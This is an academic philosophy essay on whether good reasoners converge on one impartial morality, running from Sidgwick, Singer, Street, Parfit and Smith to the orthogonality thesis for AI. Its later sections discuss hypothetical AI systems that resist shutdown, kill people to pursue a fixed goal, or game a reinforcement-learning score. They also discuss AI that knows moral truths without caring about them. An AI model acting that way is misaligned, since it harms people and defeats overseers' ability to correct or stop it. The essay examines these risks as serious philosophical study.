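3. *Benevolence.* Each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

Sidgwick's axiom of justice is close to Hare's universalizability. Sidgwick thought it self-evident but saw that it settles little. If a man treats others in a way he would complain about if they did the same to him, the axiom only requires him to point to some relevant difference. To get further, Hare relied on prescriptivity and conditional reflection, while Sidgwick added benevolence as a separate axiom.

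Sidgwick reached the duty of benevolence by comparing it with prudence. A woman choosing between a filling today and a much worse extraction next month should think of her life as a whole, in which no day matters more because of when it comes. He thought everyone's good together forms a similar whole, with individual lives as its parts. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no one's good is more important than anyone else's. He added a second intuition, that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not just at part of it. The duty of benevolence follows only from both intuitions together, and a person could accept the first while rejecting the second.

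Sidgwick also appealed to ordinary opinion. He thought a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is wrong to seek his own happiness if doing so sacrifices someone else's greater happiness and nobody else gains. This is plausible when little is at stake, as when a man's loud radio would spoil his neighbour's wedding. But the plain man would probably hesitate a good deal if he could save two strangers only by giving up his own life.

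### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick could not refute the egoist, who thinks it rational to aim only at his own greatest happiness. If the egoist says that his happiness is good, and so part of the good of the universe, Sidgwick can answer that an equal amount of someone else's happiness must be equally good. But the egoist can avoid this reply by claiming only that his happiness is what *he* has reason to pursue. Sidgwick thought that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that nobody could prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. Rawls later made a similar argument against adding up different people's preferences.

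Even people who find benevolence self-evident may think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, and Sidgwick admitted that he thought so himself. He therefore looked for some guarantee that duty and self-interest never conflict. Better laws, a better use of praise and blame, and sympathy would all bring them closer, and Sidgwick thought that selfish people miss much of what makes life enjoyable. But people sympathise most with their families and friends, so sympathy can make it harder for parents to do their duty when strangers need what their children want. Relieving other people's misery is also often unpleasant.

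A God who rewarded benevolence would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick found no intuition that such a being exists. Without such a guarantee, he concluded, people's intuitions about reasonable conduct contain a "fundamental contradiction". When duty and self-interest clash, practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops motivating people either way, so non-rational impulses determine what they do. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason, and it is a serious problem for anyone who expects convergence. Sidgwick had reflected on these questions as carefully as anybody and still could not say which of two opposite ways of life a rational person should choose.

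G. E. Moore thought the problem was a confusion. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that egoism contradicts itself by making each person's happiness the sole good, since there cannot be many sole goods. He added that God could not help, because no fact can remove a contradiction. Moore's objection would succeed if the egoist were talking about what is good absolutely. But an egoist can claim only that each person has reason to pursue his own happiness, which is no more contradictory than a bidder thinking that her rival ought to keep bidding. Divine rewards would then help, because they could ensure that acting impartially always served a person's own happiness too.

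### The escalator of reason

Peter Singer, a philosopher who had been Hare's student at Oxford, described how people could come to think impartially without setting out to. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. According to a well-known story, Thomas Hobbes opened a copy of Euclid at a theorem he was sure was impossible, then read the proof and the earlier proofs it relied on until he was convinced. Similarly, the people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know that counting would lead to fractions and then to irrational numbers.

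Singer thought ethics began with animals that help their relatives and return favours. Once such animals can talk, they can ask each other for reasons. Suppose a woman says she may take nuts that others have gathered but nobody may take hers. The others will ask what makes her different, and "It benefits me" will not persuade them. A warrior may say that his skill in fighting entitles him to a larger share. This reason is disinterested, at least in form, because anyone who fights as well would get the same share, and he would get less once he grew weak.

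People may later question their customs, especially when they learn that other societies have different ones. Herodotus describes how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment they would accept to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what payment they would accept to burn them. Both groups were horrified. Singer thought that when people look for something better than custom to settle such questions, they can extend the demand for disinterested reasons into a principle that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

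It isn't clear that Singer's escalator of reason leads to equal consideration of interests. His warrior gives a disinterested reason without weighing everyone's interests equally. Singer accepted that even "Everyone ought to do what is in his own interests" is disinterested and free of contradiction, so he argued for equal consideration by elimination.

1. People who defend some other principle, such as "Never lie", must recommend it either because it serves everyone's interests or because it is right in itself.
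2. If it serves everyone's interests, equal consideration of interests is the real basis of their ethics.
3. If they say that it is right in itself, they are either expressing a preference or claiming that there is a moral truth independent of anyone's preferences.
4. A preference should count for no more than other people's equally strong preferences.
5. Moral truths of that kind would be very mysterious, and we can explain ethics without them.
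6. So equal consideration of interests is the only rational basis left.

Line 4 already assumes equal consideration, the principle the argument is meant to support. The argument can also be used against that principle. If "Give equal weight to everyone's interests" is a moral truth, it is as mysterious as any other. If it expresses a preference of Singer's, the warrior can ask why it should govern how the group treats *his* preferences.

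The escalator may also have a stopping point. The woman has to satisfy only the people who can ask her about the nuts and make trouble if they dislike her answer. A tribe across the mountains can't ask, and neither can a pig. Singer replied in effect that reasoning tends to spread beyond the limits set by custom, and thinkers have often extended moral concern in this way. But a tribe that gives reasons only to its own members may have no wish to justify itself to anyone else. Singer was in any case discussing what morality a group would choose. He treated what it is rational for an individual to do as a different question, so his argument doesn't answer Sidgwick's egoist.

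### From Hare to Sidgwick

In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer acknowledged how ambivalent he had been about objective truth in ethics. He had called it an eternal and universal truth that one's own interests matter no more than the similar interests of others. But he had also dismissed the alternatives by using Mackie's argument that objective values would be too strange to exist. These positions conflict, because if there are no moral truths, reason cannot discover that everyone's interests matter equally.

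Anyone could avoid the impartiality that Hare's theory required by declining to say "ought". Parfit's defence of objective reasons in *On What Matters* helped persuade Singer that some things are worth caring about whatever a person wants. Suppose a patient avoids mild pain today, knowing that he will suffer agony next year as a result, only because the agony comes later. He may know all the facts and be consistent. Hare had to add a requirement of prudence to his theory to criticise him, whereas Sidgwick could say that the patient is ignoring a reason he has.

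Singer does not share Parfit's fear that life would be meaningless if morality were not objective. In the interview *Peter Singer*, he said that denying objective moral truth need not lead to nihilism as people usually understand it. He and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended Sidgwick's axiom in a 2012 paper and then in a book, *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). In the book, they also replaced Hare's preferences with happiness as the thing to maximize. But Singer now had to explain how human beings could know such truths, a question of the kind he had once put to others.

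### Street's evolutionary challenge

The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution's influence on our values poses a dilemma for believers in objective moral truth. People value their own survival, look after their children and return favours. Natural selection largely explains why, since ancestors who cared about these things left more descendants.

Moral realists may say that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if selection had given people true moral beliefs, like setting out for Bermuda, letting the wind and tides steer, and arriving there. Or they may say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who feed their children leave more descendants, whether or not they ought to feed them. Street concluded that no moral truths hold independently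 of people's attitudes.

Sidgwick had considered explanations of this general kind and thought they did not threaten his axioms, because nobody had shown that the causes of these beliefs tended to make them false. This reply is too weak to meet Street's challenge, because she needs to show only that the causes of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. Similarly, someone who learns that a clock has stopped should no longer rely on it, because it would show the same time whatever the actual time was.

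De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, made a better reply. They accept that Street's argument counts against many moral beliefs, but not against universal benevolence. A parent who cared as much about strangers as about her own children would probably have left fewer descendants, so selection should have worked against this attitude. They suggest that people arrived at benevolence by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it helped people survive, but it also lets them understand truths that were no use to their ancestors, such as those of higher mathematics.

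De Lazari-Radek and Singer then used Street's argument to resolve Sidgwick's dualism. Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that the conflict between egoism and benevolence had kept Sidgwick from concluding that there is only one rational answer to what we ought to do. If natural selection would have made people favour themselves and their relatives whether or not they had reason to, the fact that egoism seems reasonable is poor evidence for it. Benevolence has no such explanation, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that it is the rational answer.

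Singer gives a similar account of the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues suggested that the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response, though critics have questioned these results. Singer points out that our ancestors could kill by pushing but not by throwing a railway switch, and he doubts that this difference matters morally. He thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one has no similar evolutionary explanation, since humans have no natural love of mankind as such.

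### Does benevolence escape?

Even if selection did not favour universal benevolence directly, it doesn't follow that people discovered it by reason. It may be a by-product of attitudes that selection did favour. People like sweet things because sugar was once scarce and valuable, and they still like them when there is too much of it. A disposition to care for everyone nearby may likewise extend to strangers once people can see them on television. Religions that preach love for all mankind may also have spread because they could recruit anybody. Singer's story about the nuts explains how people could develop a habit of giving impartial reasons because they needed to get along with their neighbours. None of these explanations requires benevolence to be true. The comparison with mathematics does not rule them out either, because a mathematician can prove a surprising result from axioms that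 others accept, while Sidgwick offered benevolence as an axiom.

The principle of benevolence also leaves open what is good. It requires only that everyone's good count equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that pleasure is good and suffering bad. But natural selection explains well why people hate pain, since those who did not mind being burned would have died young. If this explanation discredits the belief that suffering is bad, impartial people are left with no justified view of what to promote. A hedonist may answer that we know pain is bad from feeling it, whatever its evolutionary history. That is plausible, but a mother may say that she knows just as directly that she has a special reason to care for her son. Her critic then has to explain why evolution discredits her conviction but not the hedonist's.

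Egoism may also be harder to explain away than it seems. Selection favours whatever leaves descendants, which often differs from what makes a person happy. Many parents would die for their children, for example, while an egoist might choose not to have any. Sidgwick's case for egoism also relied on the distinction between persons, and explaining why people are selfish does not show that this distinction is unimportant. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, criticises the debunking of both egoism and parts of ordinary morality. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as the 2012 paper, finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarian reasons once its assumptions about personal identity are examined along with its evolutionary origins. For example, if being the same person over time is only a matter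 of how much memory and character carry over, the distinction between persons may be less fundamental than Sidgwick thought. But Crisp also argues for a more sceptical approach to ethics, partly because equally capable philosophers disagree.

The evolutionary argument probably gives people a reason to be less confident in some partial intuitions, but it gives them no reason to accept benevolence unless they already find it convincing on reflection.

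### Parfit's two kinds of agreement

Sidgwick's fourth test required the agreement of other competent judges. Parfit took this requirement seriously, and he was partly trying to meet it when he claimed that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists are climbing the same mountain. Rule consequentialists hold that people should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

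1. Everyone ought to follow principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. This is Parfit's version of Kant's ethics.
2. Everyone has impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best.
3. Nobody's other reasons are strong enough to make this choice irrational.
4. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally choose.
5. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

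Parfit added that contractualists should accept these principles too, because nobody could reasonably reject them, since some people would have even stronger objections to any alternative.

Parfit's argument depends mostly on line 3. Suppose a flood has trapped Ruth on one rock and five strangers on another, and a boatman can reach only one of the rocks in time. The principle that would make things go best presumably tells him to save the five. Parfit claims that Ruth could rationally choose this principle, because five lives would give her a good enough reason. He doesn't claim that she must choose it to be rational. An egoist would deny that she could, and so might a father whose daughter was on the rock with Ruth, if he thinks he has decisive reason to put her life first. The argument needs impartial reasons to be strong enough to compete with love and self-interest, which is a weaker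 form of what Sidgwick claimed was self-evident.

The traditions also have to change to converge. Parfit wanted Scanlon to drop his restriction to single individuals' objections, so that the five could combine their complaints against Ruth's. Parfit's account also leaves out act utilitarians, who judge each act by its own results. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The Point of View of the Universe* notes that they side with Sidgwick in defending act utilitarianism. If executing an innocent man would do the most good, act utilitarians have to tell the sheriff to do it, while the principles that would be best for everyone to accept would probably forbid it.

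Parfit also thought that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, understood the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that he needed something like this to be true, because if people in such conditions still disagreed deeply, he would have to doubt that anyone can recognise moral truths by intuition.

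Nobody can test the prediction by putting people in these conditions, and the conditions make it easy to explain away disagreement. Bernard Williams thought that a person's reasons depend on what he already cares about. Parfit greatly admired Williams but concluded that he lacked Parfit's concept of a reason, so their dispute did not count against the prediction. Parfit may have been right about Williams. But if philosophers who reject objective reasons lack the concept, and people who favour their own families are under the distorting influence of evolution, those who remain will agree mainly because Parfit has excluded everyone else. To avoid this, he would need to identify distorting influences without relying on the conclusions people reach.

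### Everyone should favour their own children

Many people who reject egoism would also reject Sidgwick's axiom. Emma's mother would save her drowning daughter and thinks every parent ought to do the same. Her principle is universal, and it satisfies Sidgwick's axiom of justice, since being someone's parent is a difference in circumstances. She can even agree that her daughter's happiness matters no more than any other child's from the point of view of the universe, and deny only that she ought to act from that point of view.

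Impartiality also allows some favouring. Baertschi explains in *L'impartialité et le point de vue moral* that people may put their own interests first when those interests matter more. A man with a broken leg may keep his seat on the train while someone who is merely tired stands. Sidgwick thought that even someone who aims at everyone's good should mostly look after a few people close to him. A mother usually knows what her own child needs and is there to provide it.

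This justifies much of what parents do, but it may not be the justification they want. Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man has to reason that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams thought, he has "one thought too many". The mother cares for her daughter because she loves her, and would not stop if she learned that somebody else's child could use her time better. Sidgwick can reply that the world goes better if parents do not reason impartially about their children. Hare defended ordinary intuitions in the same way, but this defence leaves open what the mother should do when favouring her daughter plainly does less good.

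Singer distrusts her intuition because similar ones have misled people before. In *Outsiders*, he observes that thinkers in many times and places found it obvious that they had special obligations to people of their own race or religion. Contemporary philosophers no longer do, so he thinks that strong intuitions about fellow citizens are not good enough evidence either. This warning is fair, but the mother can point to a difference. Caring specially about someone is part of being a good parent or friend, and a friend who would drop you whenever a stranger needed him slightly more would hardly be a friend, whereas two people of the same race may have no relationship at all.

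Partial moralities have another problem, which Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose Nils and Omar each have a sick child and a different medicine. Nils's medicine would shorten his daughter's illness by one day or Omar's son's by three, and Omar's would shorten his son's illness by one day or Nils's daughter's by three. Both children recover one day sooner if each father treats his own child, but three days sooner if each treats the other's. If the fathers follow a morality that requires them to favour their own children, they do what is worse for both children, and Parfit argued that they should revise that morality for cases like this.

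They can do so without becoming impartial. Nils has good reason to agree to an exchange, because it gets his daughter well sooner, and a morality for parents could require fathers to make and keep such agreements. But if only Nils has medicine, and Omar has nothing to offer in return, Sidgwick's axiom requires Nils to give it to Omar's son, who would gain more. Nils may give it to his daughter instead, and think that Omar ought to do the same in his place.

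## Whether reason settles what an agent finally wants

Nils might accept Sidgwick's axiom and still want to give the medicine to his own daughter. Anyone who expects good reasoners to act alike therefore has to explain why they would want the same things. The philosopher Michael Smith offered an explanation in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things.

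Smith tried to reconcile three beliefs that seem to conflict. People think that moral questions have objective answers, and that accepting an answer normally gives someone a motive to act on it. But many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that people act only on desires, which differ from person to person. Hare kept the link to action and gave up moral facts, whereas Smith hoped to keep both. Suppose a smoker believes that she would want herself to stop if she were fully rational. If she has no wish to stop, she lacks a desire that she thinks it is rational to have, so she is irrational by her own standards. This connects her belief with action. If every fully rational person would also want to stop in her circumstances, her belief is about something objective.

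Hubin (1999) points out in *Converging on values* that, on Smith's view, nobody would have any normative reasons if fully rational agents did not converge in this way. Normative reasons justify an action, unlike the desires that merely explain it.

### Smith's conditions

Smith took three conditions of full rationality from Bernard Williams.

1. The agent has no false beliefs.
2. The agent has all relevant true beliefs.
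3. The agent deliberates correctly.

Correct deliberation includes finding means to one's ends, imagining the options properly, and working out what an end amounts to, such as what would make an evening entertaining. Smith added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic and must try to make her desires coherent and justified. He thought this search for coherence was by far the most important way deliberation makes people start or stop wanting things for their own sake. It is reflective equilibrium applied to desires. For example, a man who wants his sick friends and his sick neighbours to recover may come to want people in general to be healthy, because he finds that this wish makes sense of both desires.

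None of these conditions specifies what the agent must end up wanting. David Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this makes Smith's claim interesting, since anyone could guarantee agreement by counting people as rational only if they reach the approved desires.

Smith was optimistic mainly because moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be known by reasoning alone. He added that people already agree more than they realize, because sharing words like "cruel" and "brave" involves sharing attitudes. Arguments have also helped end disputes that once looked hopeless, and some present disputes plainly continue because people reason badly.

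Sobel replies that much of the argument that produced agreement in the past was a poor guide to what rational agents would want. It often relied on factual mistakes, or on a speaker who was persuasive for reasons unrelated to his argument. It was often addressed to people who already shared a moral education, or who were in no position to object. To support his claim from history, Smith would need cases in which people with radically different desires and moral vocabularies came to agree because the arguments were sound. Even universal agreement among living people would not be enough, since, as Sobel remarks, we could produce it by killing everyone who disagreed, and Smith's claim covers every possible rational agent.

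Smith also sympathised with Parfit's hope that ethics will make more progress now that many people have stopped basing it on religion. Sobel points out that this hope weakens the historical argument, because religious authority produced so much of the earlier agreement.

### Cake, wine and ideals

Suppose Carla and Dan both want Carla to have the larger slice of a cake. They want the same outcome, but only Carla wants the larger slice for herself. If each wanted it for themselves, they would be alike in a different way, and they would quarrel over it. Sobel uses a case like this to explain that Smith needs rational agents to be alike in the second way, sharing desires about what they themselves are to do or have. Philosophers call these *de se* desires.

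Sobel distinguishes both of these from agreement about what each person has reason to do, which is not enough for Smith. A householder and a burglar may agree that the burglar has reason to try the back window, given what he wants. If Hume's followers are right about reasons, fully informed people could agree in this way about everybody's reasons while wanting completely different things.

Even if all fully rational agents converged in their desires, as Smith needs, those desires might not be impartial. Sobel's simplest example is a world in which every fully rational agent desires only its own pleasure. These agents would converge in Smith's sense, and Sidgwick's egoist would be right. Smith therefore needs a further argument from shared desires to a morality that gives everyone's interests equal weight.

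Differences in taste present another problem. Smith prefers beer to wine, but careful thought seems unlikely to turn every wine drinker against wine. Smith answered that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. He can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to go to a bar that sold good wine, and a wine drinker can say the same about beer. Sobel thinks this works well for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he borrows from Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. He also wants not to be cruel *even if* he comes to want to be, so his opposition to cruelty is an ideal.

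Rational agents would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the same ideals. These include personal ideals that have little to do with morality. A man may want to go on dressing elegantly even if he stops caring how he looks, without thinking that people in old jumpers are irrational. For Smith to be right, fully rational agents would have to either have no ideals of this kind or all share the same ones. Smith could make agreement easier to reach by describing the shared ideal more generally, perhaps as living a good life, but a hermit and a gambler may both want that and still want very different lives.

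Smith claims that there are no reasons unless all rational agents would converge in their desires. It would follow, strangely, that if some possible rational agent had different desires, a woman who loves chocolate ice cream and finds vanilla disgusting would have no reason to choose chocolate, and no reason to avoid pain either. Smith argued that a desire she merely happens to have is arbitrary, and that arbitrary facts don't justify anything. Sobel answers that her liking for chocolate is arbitrary in this sense but still gives her a good reason to choose it. That seems right, so people could have reasons even if Smith is wrong that rational agents would converge. But those reasons would depend on what each person wants, so a cruel person might have no reason to be kind.

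### What deliberation can change

Hubin accepts that learning facts can settle disagreements about means, such as which welfare policy to adopt. He also thinks that facts can change final ends, the things people want for their own sake. A climber who loves danger may learn that the danger terrifies his family, and try to lose his taste for it because he cares more about them. But he changes one end because of another, and a climber who didn't care about his family could learn the same fact and keep climbing.

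Smith's argument depends mainly on the search for coherence among desires, and Hubin doubts that this search can support it. He imagines someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. This person's desires would be tidier if he wanted every kind of berry and no citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake he is making now.

Anyone could get agreement on morality by declaring it irrational not to want less suffering in the world. Hubin calls this trick "too easy to be worth doing" and says that Smith doesn't use it. Without it, the result depends on what people want to begin with. Suppose two people each want their own friends to flourish. If they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, making their desires more coherent may lead both to want everyone to flourish, which is an impartial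 desire. But someone who wants other people to suffer and die, for its own sake, can also make his desires more coherent. If he started by hating only his neighbours and found no relevant difference between them and strangers, he might come to hate everyone.

Hubin adds that better reasoning may make people disagree more. Two people who differ slightly over income tax may each look for principles behind their views, and one may become a radical egalitarian while the other comes to reject nearly all redistribution. Even one person's desires may fit two systems equally well, as Ann's and Ben's shared intuition fitted two principles. There may then be no single answer to what even one person would want if she were fully rational, which is a serious problem for Smith's definition of reasons.

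Human beings might still agree a good deal, because they start with similar desires or like to agree with the people around them. Hubin thinks this would be a fact about human nature and would not show that reason requires anyone to agree.

### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard's imaginary coherent Caligula is a harder test of Smith's claim than any actual human being. He wants above all to make other people suffer, but he has no false beliefs, his plans serve his aims, and none of his desires conflict. The real emperor may have been frightened, confused or ill, but this Caligula fully understands what he is doing and what it is like for his victims.

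If such an agent is possible, fully rational agents don't all want the same thing. Smith could reply that Caligula's desires can't be justified, because Caligula will find no answer when he asks himself why suffering is worth producing. But a kind person who asks why happiness is worth producing may find no answer either. Smith could add that Caligula draws an arbitrary line if he enjoys other people's pain and hates his own. That would be a fair criticism of some Caligulas, but another might welcome pain wherever it occurs, including in himself, which would make him as impartial as Sidgwick but with the opposite aim.

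Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people. She thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person values and what follows from those values, so someone who consistently values suffering has reasons to cause it. She makes this easier to accept by pointing out that probably no real person has such perfectly consistent values. If we imagined Caligula in enough detail, he might seem less like a wicked man and more like a creature of another kind. His reasons to torture people also don't take away anyone else's reasons to stop him.

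Realists such as Parfit think Street concedes too much, and that a person can be irrational without any false belief or conflict among his desires. Parfit's example is a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this example to cast doubt on the idea that intelligence can be combined with any ends.

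The man seems irrational, but he is also in conflict with himself. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)* reports, Street observed that his earlier self would have to plot to make his Tuesday self go through with the agony. We can criticise him for that conflict without claiming that he has missed a truth about Tuesdays. Caligula has no such conflict, so he is a better test of whether reason alone can condemn someone's final ends, and it is much less clear that he is irrational.

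### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have taken up the same dispute. In a 2012 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goals. He called this the orthogonality thesis, comparing intelligence and final goals to two axes at right angles on a graph. By intelligence he meant roughly skill in instrumental reasoning, which is finding good means to an end. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

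Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and no machine could function with a goal so complicated that writing it down took five planets' worth of material. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goals that avoid these problems.

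He argues that anyone who denies even this version must accept some very strong claims. They would have to say that there is some end, such as counting grains of sand, that nothing could pursue efficiently. A whole society determined to build an efficient sand-counting machine would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. So would a society that set out to do the counting itself. This seems hard to believe, since people who can organise a census could presumably organise a count of sand.

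Armstrong's argument shows that intelligence, in the sense of efficiency, can *serve* almost any end, but not that a fully rational agent in Smith's sense could have almost any final end. A society might count sand because someone had threatened to destroy the society if it didn't, and its final end would then be survival. Smith could also agree that an efficient sand-counter is possible but deny that it deliberates correctly. This would not trouble Armstrong, because he asks whether high intelligence allows us to presume that an agent will be moral, and by intelligence he means only the ability to achieve ends.

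*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that intelligent agents with terrible ends are possible from a stronger claim about the machines people are likely to build. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the possibility of a coherent Caligula doesn't show that there are many. But the first is enough to refute the claim that capable reasoning always leads to one morality.

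### Reassessing one's ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's thesis holds only for a narrow kind of intelligence. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as something that far exceeds human beings in virtually every kind of thinking that matters. Human beings can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence should be able to do this too.

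Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go. People who worry about such machines suppose it might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could have these thoughts but not the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. It has already stopped thinking only about the board, so it seems arbitrary to suppose its thinking would go no further.

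Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could consider any of these thoughts but would need some standard for judging them. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants only paperclips while it is deciding, so it will judge each choice by how many paperclips it leads to, and will nearly always keep its present goal.

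There are exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the first machine, along with every paperclip it can find, unless the first machine adopts the new end. It might also promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first machine agrees. The first machine would then change its final end, but for the sake of paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind this way would never have had paperclips as its final end. It would have wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final end, which is what his critics deny.

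In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung gave a reply that depends less on this assumption. He points out that Bostrom's thesis is about ends, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher and be able to revise its ends, but have no motive to do so. Dung applies this to Peter Railton's suggestion, based partly on studies of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If Railton is right, intelligent machines will probably be good at recognising moral considerations but may still not care about them.

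People seem to revise their final ends, so Dung has to explain why machines might not. He first suggests that people's real final ends may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. This is hard to believe of a nun who loses her faith and leaves her convent, because the religious life she gave up was not plausibly a means of satisfying such drives.

His other suggestion is more convincing. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn a high score under a rule that someone else has chosen. They can use the same methods with almost any scoring rule. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle forever collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Their skill at earning points did not make the points worth having. Dung admits that training a system to handle a wide range of difficult real-world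 tasks might not work with every scoring rule, and that his argument may not cover systems trained in other ways.

Müller and Cannon are right that intelligent agents can reassess their ends, but people usually do this by appealing to other things they care about. An adult lets a child win a game because he cares more about the child than the game, and a climber gives up dangerous climbs for his family. Someone with many ends can criticise each in light of the others, though his conclusions will depend partly on which ends he has. A machine with only one end would have no basis for criticising it, unless there are moral truths that could motivate it regardless of what it wanted.

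### Knowing a moral truth and not caring

A realist can argue that a superior reasoner would discover moral truths just as it would discover new theorems, and would then give up making paperclips. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them makes the agent act on them. He is sceptical, but he accepts that if all three are true, most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine is wrong.

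Many specialists accept some of these claims. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Dung cites, about 65% of those who study the nature of morality accept or lean towards realism. About 41% accept or lean towards internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, and about 45% favour externalism. If these opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both realism and internalism. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

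Some forms of internalism would not help the realist. Many internalists say only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. They may also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one, so the machine might be slightly reluctant to kill people but still do it.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism gives no protection against a dangerous superintelligence. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but have no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that she could exist, but they say that she isn't making sincere moral judgments and that she uses "ought" in inverted commas, as Hare said some people do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say the same about it, but the truth of their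 theory would not have prevented the killing.

A realist might answer that a machine which makes no sincere moral judgments doesn't know the moral truths, so it isn't superior to human beings in every respect. But this answer makes caring a part of knowing, much as Hare did when he said that a torturer who isn't moved doesn't fully know what his victim's suffering is like. The machine could know every other fact and prove every theorem without this kind of knowledge, and the realist would still have to explain why greater intelligence should lead to it.

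An externalist can hold that there are moral truths and accept that some agents will know them and not care, so on this view Caligula is no threat to realism. Hassan notes in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that many philosophers count lasting disagreement among rational, informed people against realism. But Caligula needn't disagree with anyone about morality. He may agree that torture is wrong and torture people anyway. He would then be an amoralist in practice and an exception to the claim that good reasoners act on one impartial morality.

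Street has another argument against realists who say that Caligula is simply mistaken about what is worth wanting. There are countless consistent sets of values, and if the truth doesn't depend on what anyone values, she thinks that expecting our own set to be the true one is like expecting to win a lottery with a single ticket. Realists can reply that the sets needn't all have the same chance of being true, since some are much more plausible than others. That reply is fair, but a Caligula who judged plausibility by his own values could defend them in the same way.

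### Agreement, accuracy and motivation

In their Forethought essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill distinguish three properties that people often conflate. Convergence is *widespread* if most people with power come to share a moral view, *accurate* if that view is correct, and *motivational* if those people are moved to act on it. One can occur without the others, since everyone might agree on a mistaken view and act on it, or a society might learn the correct view and do nothing about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the combination of all three "WAM-convergence" and doubt that it is likely even under reasonably good conditions.

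The motive Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind is a desire to do what is best, *whatever that turns out to be*. Suppose Alice gives money to the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on giving after learning that something else was better, she is moved by the plight of the poor instead. The truth would bring together people who start with different concerns only if they had the desire to do what is best. Smith, however, had argued in *The Moral Problem* that good people care directly about things like their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing what is right is a kind of fetish. If he was right, good people don't mainly act on the motive that would do most for convergence.

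The distinction matters when people imagine that intelligent machines will settle moral questions for them. Forethought expects AI systems to become better at ethical reasoning than any human, and to help people explore far more arguments than they could alone. But politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out plans rather than whether the plans are worthwhile. A dictator with a brilliant adviser could do the same. Some readers of the essay's drafts thought, under the right conditions, even a dictator would discover what is good and then pursue it. He might, but only if he asked what is good and cared about the answer.

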